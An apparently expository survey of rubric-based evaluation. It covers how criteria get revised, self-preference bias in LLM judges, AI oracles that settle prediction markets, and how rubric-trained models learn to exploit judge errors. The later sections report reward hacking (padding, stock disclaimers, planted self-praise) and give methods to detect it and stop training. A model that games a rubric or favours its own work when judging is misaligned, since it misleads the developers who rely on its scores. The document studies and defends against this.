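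Other studies suggest that revision helps in some settings but not in others. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed rubrics with evolving ones, made using the method from *DR Tulu* (2025), on four tests of social understanding. The scores were within a point of each other on all four. The paper's own method generates small tests to decide between the model's current answers. Updating these tests during training raised accuracy from 46.57% to 77.77% on free-form questions about users' preferences, but by only about 2 points when the model had to choose from a fixed list of sentiments. Updating probably matters more when the model's answers change, because old tests then compare answers it no longer gives.

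If a task is so easy that every answer is equally good, no rubric can separate them. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a requirement to the task as well as criteria to the rubric. Average scores on instruction following were 50.51 with fixed rubrics, 51.04 when only the rubrics changed, and 51.96 when the tasks changed too. Adding requirements worked slightly better than replacing old ones or rewriting the whole task.

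### New criteria that cancel old ones

Ong and colleagues also describe a case in which revision cancelled out the existing criteria. The task was to decide whether a clip from a talk about light contained a joke. It contained none, and two criteria rewarded answers that argued this. When the rubric writer returned to the clip, it added two more criteria with the same wording but a weight of −1, so an answer that met the original criteria now gained two points and lost two.

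Four of the eight answers met both original criteria. The copies lowered the scores of three from 0.25 to 0. The fourth, which had also incurred a separate penalty, fell from 0.125 to −0.125. Two other answers scored about 0.06 with or without the copies, because they partly met criteria based on the false assumption that there was a joke. With the copies included, those two scored highest, so training would have favoured them.

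The rubric writer's prompt had forbidden such mirror-image criteria. The system also removes criteria that give every answer the same score, but a reversed copy's scores vary just as much as the original's, so it can pass this filter. A better check would look for pairs of criteria that get the same finding on every answer but have opposite signs. Ong and colleagues don't report how often these conflicts occur. Their rubric writer was a fairly small 9B model.

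Limiting what a revision can change would also help. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) lets a model reword a penalty but not change its purpose or points. If the model makes the penalty stricter, the new version should still apply to everything the old one did. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria on which every answer gets full marks, but keeps each criterion's maximum points the same.

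A criterion that every answer meets can still be important. If all answers to a medical question say when to seek emergency care, a criterion that rewards this advice no longer separates them, but it may be the reason they keep including it. Developers could make the advice a minimum requirement, which would preserve the incentive to include it and free the criterion's points for something else.

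### Changing criteria after people rely on them

A developer can change a rubric during training without breaking a promise to anyone. The scores only determine which answers the training algorithm makes more likely, and the developer wants the model to meet the latest standard. In contracts and prediction markets, the criteria determine who gets paid, and people have already chosen a price, a design or a bet because of the wording. Changing it later can take away something they paid for.

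Suppose the vendor in the bonus example spends $60,000 on the work and achieves 12%, enough to earn the $100,000. The client then raises the threshold from 10% to 15%. The client may sincerely, and even correctly, believe that 15% is a better standard, but the vendor could have aimed for 15% or asked for a larger bonus if it had known. Traders who bought Yes before Polymarket changed the rules of the Strategy market had the same complaint. The possibility of such a change also weakens the incentive, because if the vendor expects a 50% chance of losing the bonus this way, the bonus is worth only $50,000 to it, less than the $60,000 it would spend on the work.

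Fixed terms can protect a vendor that exploits them, for example by hiding slow orders in an unmeasured queue. That vendor would have a weak claim to have relied on the clause in good faith, but a client that could rewrite the clause to stop it could do the same to an honest vendor. It's fairer to ban such tricks in the original clause and have a neutral arbitrator decide whether the vendor used one.

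Software projects and benchmarks need less protection. A user who changes the acceptance tests halfway through a build may waste computing time, but the change is unfair only if someone's pay or reputation depends on the result. When a benchmark changes, old and new scores are no longer comparable, so its maintainers should either rerun the earlier models or report each version's scores separately.

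### Versions, commitments and amendments

A version record should include the exact text of the criteria, its date, who or what drafted it, and the reason for each change. If a bad answer prompted the change, the record should include that answer too. Every score should be listed with the version of the criteria and the judge used to produce it. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a higher score came from better work or an easier rubric.

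When money depends on the result, the drafter should commit to a version of the criteria before the work or betting begins. Usually this means giving everyone the text. If the criteria have to stay secret, as with hidden tests, the drafter can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Once the drafter reveals the file, anyone can check that it matches the hash. The file should include a long random string, since a performer could otherwise discover short criteria by guessing them and comparing hashes. A matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed, so the drafter still has to test the criteria before committing to them.

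The parties should also agree in advance on how they can change the criteria. For the bonus contract, the procedure could be:

1. Either party can propose a change in writing and explain the reason.
2. A change requires both parties' consent and applies only to work that starts afterward.
3. Once a result is known, an arbitrator applies the version that was in force when the work began.
4. If that version doesn't settle the matter, the client pays half the bonus.

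If people disagree about whether a proposed edit is a clarification or a real change, they can apply both versions to the same list of sample results, including those that seem most likely. If a result that clearly passed under the old wording fails under the new one, or the reverse, the edit is a real change.

A prediction market exchange can't ask thousands of traders to consent to a rule change. It could instead allow changes only before the facts are known, and offer to buy back contracts at the last price before each change. The traders who accepted would mainly be those who lost from the change, so the exchange would bear much of the cost and have a financial reason to test the rule before trading opened.

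## Choosing who applies the criteria

Someone still has to decide whether the work meets the criteria, however well the parties have tested them. A model in that role may show self-preference bias, judging its own work more leniently than other models' work, even when the criterion is as plain as "no commas".

### Separating bias from leniency

A judge that passes a lot of its own bad work may simply be lenient with everyone. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins therefore looked only at criteria that a piece of work had failed, and counted how often the judge passed it anyway. They then compared two rates:

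bias ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that treats all work alike has a ratio of 1. The second rate leaves out other models from the judge's family, because the judge may favour them too.

Twelve models from five families produced work and judged it on three benchmarks. IFEval contains 541 requests with instructions that a program can check. For LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the judges decided whether code passed each of 5,685 tests, and the test results supplied the right answers. HealthBench has no answer key, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family. The table shows six of the twelve judges.

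| Judge | Accuracy, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, IFEval | Ratio, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

Several judges showed no bias on at least one benchmark. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B did not clearly favour their own code, and both Llama models judged their own medical answers more harshly than other models' answers. On IFEval, most ratios were too uncertain to distinguish from 1, including GPT-5's. A judge's ratio on one task therefore does not reliably predict its ratio on another.

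GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests on LiveCodeBench correctly, yet it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. Both can be true because false passes are a small share of all verdicts. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 tests on its own code and 1,000 on the code of each of ten unrelated models. Its own code fails 100 tests, and the judge passes 20 of those, or 20%. The other models' code fails 3,000 tests, and the judge passes 30 of those, or 1%. The judge is 20 times as likely to pass its own failures, but the 50 false passes make up less than 0.5% of the 11,000 verdicts, so it could make another 280 mistakes and still be 97% accurate.

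Some of GPT-5's ratio is probably because a strong programmer's mistakes tend to be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only work that the twelve judges had found about equally hard to assess, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. In the easiest group, GPT-5 passed none of its own failures.

### What the bias does to scores

On HealthBench, the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 points out of 100 more than its reference score, after an adjustment for its general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points more. GPT-5 led the reference ranking by 8 points, so the extra points didn't affect who came first. But only 4.4 points separated the models in second and fourth place, so an extra 4.6 points could have changed their order.

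These figures are probably too low for some judges, because the reference included a vote from each judge's own model family. GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to about 1.67 when the researchers left its family out of the reference. The bias was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

More reasoning did not help either. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned more on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to at least 1.55.

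Newer models show the same tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The bias persisted when the judges had no rubric. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 0.09 positions, so hiding names does not solve the problem.

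This study had no answer key, so a judge that preferred its own answer may sometimes have been right. Honest judges with different beliefs would probably also produce this result, since a model that rates a treatment as best will recommend it when answering and reward it when judging.

### Five ways to separate the judge from the performer

Developers can choose a judge that has less in common with the performer, usually at a higher cost.

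| Judge | What it removes | What can remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new conversation | The influence of the performer's earlier reasoning | The model's beliefs, habits and preference for its own work | One more call |
| Another model from the family | Some of the preference for the performer's own output | Preference for the family, and errors from similar training | Possibly a weaker judge |
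| A model from another family | Most of the family preference | Mistakes that many models make | A second supplier, which sees the work |
| A panel from several families | Any one judge's control of the verdict | Mistakes that most of the panel makes | A call to every judge, and a rule for ties |
| A person | Direct dependence on a model's preferences | Fatigue, personal stakes and honest disagreement | Pay and time |

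Applying the criteria in a new conversation is the cheapest option, and Anthropic's Outcomes feature uses it. It stops the judge from adopting the performer's justifications for its work. But the judges in Pombal and colleagues' study saw only the conversation and the criteria, and GPT-5's ratio was still 20.

Having another model from the same family judge a model's work helps less than one might expect. GPT-oss-120B was about nine times as likely to pass GPT-5's coding failures as those of unrelated models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost as lenient with Claude Sonnet's code as with its own, with ratios of 1.70 and 1.71 respectively.

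A judge from another family should remove most of this preference, but it also has to be good at the task. On LiveCodeBench, replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet would lower accuracy by only 2 points, while replacing it with Llama 4 Maverick would lower it by 18. If the work comes from two competing families, the judge should come from a third.

Panels worked better in one experiment than in another. Pombal and colleagues had five judges, one from each of five model families, vote on every criterion. For GPT-5's code, the ratio fell from 20.15 with GPT-5 as the judge to 4.18 with the panel. For Claude Sonnet's code, it fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically clear.

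The remaining ratio of 4.18 probably isn't all due to favouritism. GPT-5 had one vote in five, so at least two judges from other families had to agree whenever the panel passed a failure. More likely, those judges missed GPT-5's mistakes too. The judges made the same errors more often than chance would explain, even on criteria that every model's work had failed. A larger panel would not fix mistakes that most of its members make.

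A person avoids these shared errors but costs far more. At one minute per criterion and $100 an hour, checking HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for a single model would take a clinician about 809 hours and cost about $81,000. Developers can have people check only the criteria on which the panel disagrees, plus a random sample of those on which it agrees, since a unanimous panel can still be wrong.

None of this is necessary when a program can check the criterion, because code that searches for a comma gives the same result no matter who wrote the text.

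### Models that settle prediction markets

Disputed markets are harder to judge, because the facts and the wording can both be in doubt. Wen and colleagues found that models could barely predict which markets would end in a dispute. They also tested whether models could decide disputes that had already begun. They gave five models web search and the rules for 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had a final result. The models had to use only information from before the UMA vote. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

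| Model | Agreed with the final result | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The best models were consistent and usually matched the vote. But the search version of GPT-4o was more consistent than the ordinary version and agreed with the result less often. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the markets ended in No, so it's hard to tell how much better the models did than a judge that always gave the same answer.

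In earlier work with a single model, accuracy varied by subject. Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025), in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, used GPT-4o to settle 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. An oracle here is a system that reports real-world results to a blockchain. GPT-4o was right 89.3% of the time overall, 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. A sports result usually has one official source. The model had more trouble with questions that require counting events over a period, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March.

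Kota's thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether several models could do better together than one alone. Three models from different developers received the same articles about 1,189 Kalshi questions and decided how each question had resolved.

| Method | Matched Kalshi's result |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
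| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after a debate | 76.11% |

If three models of this quality made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. All three models concluded that the actor Glen Powell had not hosted *Saturday Night Live*, because none of the ten articles they received mentioned that he had. More judges reading the same articles would probably have made the same mistake.

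Confident models did talk others out of correct answers, as Kota says, but this explains little of the drop in accuracy after debates. The debates changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of only two. When all three models agreed before debating, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for unanimous answers in the version without debate. So the models in the debate version were already doing worse before they debated, perhaps because their prompts were different. The experiment shows that debate didn't help, but not that it did much harm.

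Disagreement among the models better indicated which rulings needed a person. When the models split, the majority was right 57.8% of the time. When they were unanimous and their average confidence was above the median, they were right 97.9% of the time. This group included 563 questions, or 47% of the total. Kota proposes settling those automatically and sending the rest to people. Automatic settlement would still have paid the wrong side on about 12 of the 563 questions, and accuracy might be lower on new questions because the confidence cutoff came from the same data.

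### Whether agreement means correctness

These studies count a model as right when it matches an official ruling. The ruling on a football score is almost always true, but a dispute over wording may have no independent answer to check the ruling against. UMA voters also earn money by siding with the majority, so 90% agreement in such disputes mainly shows that a model can anticipate the vote.

In the Strategy dispute, for example, the vote came after Polymarket had added its note to the rules. A model that applied the original rule could reasonably answer Yes, but the comparison would count that answer as an error.

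Market prices could worsen this circularity. According to Kota, UMA's own AI tool checks its answers against live Polymarket prices. Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* describes a planned system for subjective markets that would combine frontier models with data on traders' orders. Once the facts are known, the price of a disputed contract is largely a forecast of the ruling, so a judge that consults the price is relying partly on forecasts of its own decision. A wealthy trader could also try to influence the ruling by moving the price.

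A better test would have readers with no stake in the outcome decide sample cases before the event, then check whether the model gives the same answers afterward, when news reports, prices and traders' arguments favour one side.

### Asking a model what a contract means

Legal scholars are having a similar argument about contracts. In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) gave models the original agreements from well-known contract cases and argued that models can help courts find ordinary meanings, measure ambiguity and fill gaps. Some judges have tried this. US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether insurance for landscaping covered installing an in-ground trampoline.

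*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) summarizes the case for judges using models to interpret phrases. A model might reflect how most people read a phrase better than one judge's intuition does. Using one could also stop judges from picking whichever dictionary suits them, and it costs very little.

Those benefits depend on getting the same answer when someone rewords the question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance scenarios, asking about each in nine ways, such as whether the customer is covered and whether the customer is *not* covered. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict every time. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but it gave the same verdict in at least eight of the nine versions for only 68 of the 138 scenarios.

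Some of the questions would confuse people too, such as the one asking whether the model disagrees that the customer is not covered. Yet even without the four most troublesome versions, the verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time. Parties could therefore keep rewording the question until the model gave the answer they wanted, a practice the researchers call "prompt shopping".

At best, GPT-4's answers matched the majority view of human readers 83% of the time, while always answering that the customer is covered would have matched it 61% of the time. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond following instructions. The researchers chose them to test the claim that training on enormous amounts of text is enough to make a model a good guide to ordinary meaning, so current models may be steadier than the ones tested.

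Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that a model's answers could be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, since nothing guarantees that they match what the relevant speakers mean.

Arbel and Hoffman responded by creating questions with known answers. In *Generative Gap Filling*, they blanked out a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and models to pick the original from four options. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and models 88% of the time. This is strong evidence that models can recover a term the parties agreed on, but weaker evidence about how well they interpret words whose meaning the parties never agreed on. Picking from four options is also easier than writing the missing term.

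The models also relied heavily on what contracts usually say. Hoffman reports in *Contract MadLibs* that they were right 68% of the time without seeing the contract. When the parties had chosen an unusual term, the models were right only about 60% of the time, even with the contract. The five commercial contracts that all six models got wrong each reversed the usual market arrangement. A party that bargained for unusual protection is therefore most at risk if the contract omits it and a model fills the gap.

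Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties add a "Choice of Model" clause, which names the model and the procedure for resolving omitted or ambiguous terms. Both sides could then run the draft through that model before signing and rewrite any term whose interpretation they dislike. The clause should also fix the wording of the question to prevent prompt shopping. It should specify the model's version too, because Arbel and Hoffman would otherwise let later versions apply, and a later version might interpret the same contract differently.

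### When one family drafts and rules

The criteria in Pombal and colleagues' experiments came from existing benchmarks, so their ratios don't measure what happens when a model from the judge's family also wrote the criteria. That arrangement adds at least two risks.

The judge may miss the same unclear wording as the drafter, especially if both are copies of one model. Suppose a model writes a contract clause that awards a bonus for "substantial improvement", and another copy later rules on whether a 12% gain qualifies. If the model tends to treat 10% as substantial, both copies will find the clause clear and the bonus due. The rulings will look consistent, even if the client thought "substantial" meant 25% and never had a reason to ask.

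The second risk is that one party can learn the ruling in advance. The vendor could try twenty wordings on the model and choose one that leads the model to award the bonus for a 12% gain 95% of the time. That would be worth as much to the vendor as being the arbitrator. Testing the draft before signing reduces this risk only if the client tests it too.

Changing the judge after the criteria are drafted may not correct a faulty criterion, because even an impartial judge will apply it as written. In the translation study, for instance, GPT-4.1 kept most of its advantage under independent scoring because that advantage came from the test itself.

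When criteria decide payments, the parties should therefore use a model from a different family than the drafting model, both to review the draft and to judge the work, and let a person settle the cases on which models disagree. A developer scoring thousands of routine answers may not be able to afford an outside judge for each one, but a rubric used for all of them needs only one outside review, which costs little more than a single model call.

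## Detecting when scores stop tracking quality

Even a careful review can miss small gaps in a rubric. In one-off grading, such a gap throws scores off by a few points, but in training the model learns to exploit it, because the algorithm reinforces answers that earn undeserved credit. In a study Scale AI published in May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues had a judge grade about a million answers in each medical training run, so even a rare mistake had many chances to be rewarded. The training score rises whether the model is improving or exploiting mistakes, so developers need other evidence to tell which.

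### Two faults behind a rising score

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubrics from the RubricHub collection. In each domain, the runs differed only in the judge that set the reward. The researchers compared both judges with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that was not used in training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 92% in both domains.

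By grading with the same rubric, the panel could catch cases where the training judge gave credit for unmet criteria. It could also compare answers without the rubric to catch failures that the rubric left out.

To track false credit, the researchers measured the exploitation rate every 25 training steps. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous check.

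exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject 65 of them. The exploitation rate is then 65%. A criterion that only two members reject isn't included in the 65, so the measure is conservative.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and 19% and 28% in science. The medical rate under the weak judge also rose by about 25 points when the performer was a larger model, with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

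The share of new credits that are false can rise even if the model isn't getting better at fooling the judge, because it also rises when the model makes fewer real gains. If 39 of 100 new credits are false, the rate is 39%. If the model later makes only 21 real gains while the judge still gives 39 false credits, the rate is 39/60, or 65%. Developers should therefore track the number of false credits as well as the rate.

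The panel can also be wrong. GPT-OSS-120B matched human experts' verdicts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge may have been correct.

HealthBench was a more independent check because physicians wrote its rubrics and a different model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. The model trained against the weak judge improved from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The weak judge's own score did not show this decline and kept rising almost to the end. The model trained against the strong judge reached 31.6% by step 450.

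### How judges give false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Judge's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a dose and a daily maximum, and the answer gives only the dose |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a warning not to drive, and the answer says only that the drug causes drowsiness |
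| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | The criterion requires a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, and the answer discusses blood sugar |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. Better wording should therefore help whichever judge a developer uses. A drafter can split compound criteria and specify when an answer must state something explicitly.

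Drafters also need to know the judge's instructions. Under this study's instructions, an answer doesn't have to include every example that a criterion lists after "such as", "for example" or "including". An answer that mentions only chest pain could therefore meet a criterion requiring "warning signs, including chest pain and fainting".

*MetaRubric* (2026) found the same pattern in a different model trained on HealthBench. The training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger judges fell, and the training judge kept giving credit for content that the answers left out completely.

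### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

A gap in the rubric matters more to drafters than a judging error, because a better judge doesn't fix it. After the medical run with the strong judge, panel members using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

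| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Part of this reversal may come from the judges' instructions in the comparison without a rubric, which were to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they penalize what the trained model had learned to do. The size of the effect also depends on the questions, since the overall rating fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench questions, from 4.64 to 4.41.

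By GPT-5.4's ratings, using a stronger judge still cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

### Why adding content pays

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of content, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

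Training raised the share of presence criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The model improved most on criteria that require safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a stock sentence can satisfy many of them. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

Longer answers also contained more false claims, although each claim was about as likely to be true as before. If 10% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and one with 50 has five. A rubric that checks only whether certain facts appear will reward the longer answer without penalizing the three extra errors. The findings are correlations from one training run per setting, so they don't prove that presence criteria caused the decline.

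One remedy is to add negative criteria, which describe faults. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested this with a model that judged which of two sets of search results was more useful. The model agreed with people 79.3% of the time with the full rubric and 72.8% without the negative criteria, a bigger drop than from removing any other part. But Gunjal and colleagues saw no change when they removed model-written pitfalls from their medical rubrics, so negative criteria probably help only if they describe mistakes that performers actually make.

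### When easy points make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes part of the decline to the way rubrics add up points, which means a reminder to drink water can make up for failing to tell someone to call an ambulance. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, the same kind of rubric used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria about whether the answer makes the right decision for the user.

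| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Points added up, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Redesigned rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

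Ordinary rubric training raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When the whole prompt was "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In another answer, the advice to call emergency services first appeared after 2,165 characters.

Much shorter answers were hardly more appropriate, so length was more a symptom than a cause. Changing how the points combined helped more, even when the wording of every criterion stayed the same. The redesigned rubrics also had each group of criteria rewritten as a description of what one stage of the consultation should achieve, with a failure clause that cancels the group's points. These rubrics recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost.

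With the redesigned rubrics, appropriateness remained well below the untrained model's because the group scores were still added together. A model could no longer make up for a missed decision within a group, but it could still gain points by adding material for another group. A larger model showed the same pattern, with appropriateness of 62.5 before training, 29.5 after ordinary rubric training and 45.8 with the redesigned rubrics.

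A simpler method did better on this measure. Training the model to imitate sample answers that had scored well on rubrics, instead of using reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about as high as with the redesign. This version did worse on some tests outside medicine, including GPQA-Diamond, where the larger model lost 12 points. Even so, a developer with good sample answers should try imitation before optimizing against a rubric.

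The problem also varies by subject. On a separate measure of appropriateness, ordinary rubric training lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Judges without a rubric also almost always preferred the trained model's writing. The researchers couldn't fully explain why writing improved.

### Finding the start of hacking in training logs

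Developers rarely know exactly when a model starts exploiting its criteria, which makes it hard to test warning systems. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a testbed called CHERRL. One judge scores answers normally, and a second adds a bonus for a planted feature, such as self-praise. The model trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

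The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. It started doing so between step 68, for friendly closing phrases, and step 478, for self-praise. It exploited features earliest when they already tended to appear in good answers. A developer should therefore look first for habits that resemble good writing, such as a polite ending or a tidy summary.

Wang and colleagues then tested how well several detectors could find the starting point from the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores alone. The best, an agent they designed for the job and ran on Qwen3.5-plus, caught all six cases. Its estimates were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them from one run where the feature spread gradually. A general coding agent using the same model was off by 198 steps, and Claude Code with Opus by 274. Simple monitors given a few answers from each of 16 fixed points missed three of the six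 cases, even with the scores included.

The successful agents compared early and late answers, picked out a suspicious pattern, measured how common it was at several points, and then searched more closely around the rise. A person can do the same. Looking only at the first and last answers isn't enough. In one trial, an agent that did so put the start of the rise at step 631, when it was really at about step 116.

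These results probably overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. The researchers tested them only on runs that contained hacking, so their false alarm rate is unknown. The planted features also left visible patterns in the text. A missing adjustment for debt in a company valuation would be much harder to spot this way.

### A monitoring routine

Developers can begin before training by editing some of the untrained model's answers and checking how the score changes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, less than the 1.1-point change from a paraphrase that kept the meaning. The rubric therefore rewarded superficial mentions and barely penalised the loss of important advice. Adversarial repair, as in *RubricArmor* (2026), can then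 fix some of the gaps, but developers still have to watch what happens during training.

**A separate reference standard.** About every 25 steps, a stronger judge should grade the model's answers to a fixed set of held-out questions. The judge should come from a different model family than the model in training, to limit self-preference bias. Where possible, its rubrics should come from experts who haven't seen the training rubrics. Frequent checks matter early on. *Scoring Higher* reports that in repeats of its medical runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

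The warning sign is a reference score that falls while the training score rises. A large gap between the two is weak evidence by itself, because one judge may be stricter. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded a model's answers to HealthBench's difficult questions with both GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. Claude cost 20 times as much per token, but a developer needs it only for periodic checks. Grading 300 answers every 25 steps of the Scale AI medical run would have raised the cost of judging by a little over 10%.

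At the same checks, judges should compare the current model's answers with the original model's, seeing each pair in both orders and without any criteria. Only this comparison can reveal what the rubric leaves out. It needs more than one judge because judges can value different things. On the science questions in *Scoring Higher*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained model, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in about 90% of the pairs where it had a clear preference. When judges split like this, a person has to decide whether the extra detail is worth the extra length.

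The comparison can also show that training worked. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the gains persisted when two judges from different families scored the answers without the rubric. Those judges had a trusted answer to compare against, which makes the check more reliable.

Developers should record the average length of the model's answers, the number of factual claims and the number of false ones. They should also track scores for different kinds of criteria separately, because the total can hide a decline in one of them. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that scores on conciseness criteria fell steadily while the total rose, as the model padded its answers to satisfy other criteria.

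**The self-internalization gap.** Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge at all. The model first writes answers with the rubric in view. The developer then calculates how likely the same model would have been to write those exact words without it:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

If the averages per token (a word or part of a word) are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to do without the rubric what it would do with the rubric in its prompt. When the gap stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning what the rubric requires.

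In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But the gap can't be used to detect what the rubric omits. Under the strong judge, it kept closing until the end of training, even though by then judges without the rubric preferred the original medical model.

### When to stop

A developer should choose the stopping rule before training starts, or it will be tempting to explain away a bad result. One reasonable version is:

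1. Stop if the reference score goes two checks in a row without a new high.
2. Stop if judges without the rubric prefer the original model at two checks in a row, by more than chance would explain.
3. Keep the version with the highest reference score among those that the original model did not beat.

Applied to Mahmoud and colleagues' HealthBench scores, taken every 50 steps, the first condition would have stopped the weak-judge run at step 300 and kept the version from step 200. It would have stopped the strong-judge run at step 450 and kept the version from step 350. The second condition is meant for runs like the strong-judge one, where the rubric score looked healthy to the end. With 300 clear preferences, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so a 53–47 split against the trained model could easily be due to chance.

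Stopping saves the best version so far, but the next run will go the same way unless the developer fixes the cause.

| What the checks show | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The panel rejects more and more of the new credits | The judge | Use a stronger judge, or split and clarify the criteria |
| The panel confirms the credits, but judges without the rubric prefer the original model | The rubric | Add penalties for the new faults, or group criteria so that easy points can't replace a key decision |
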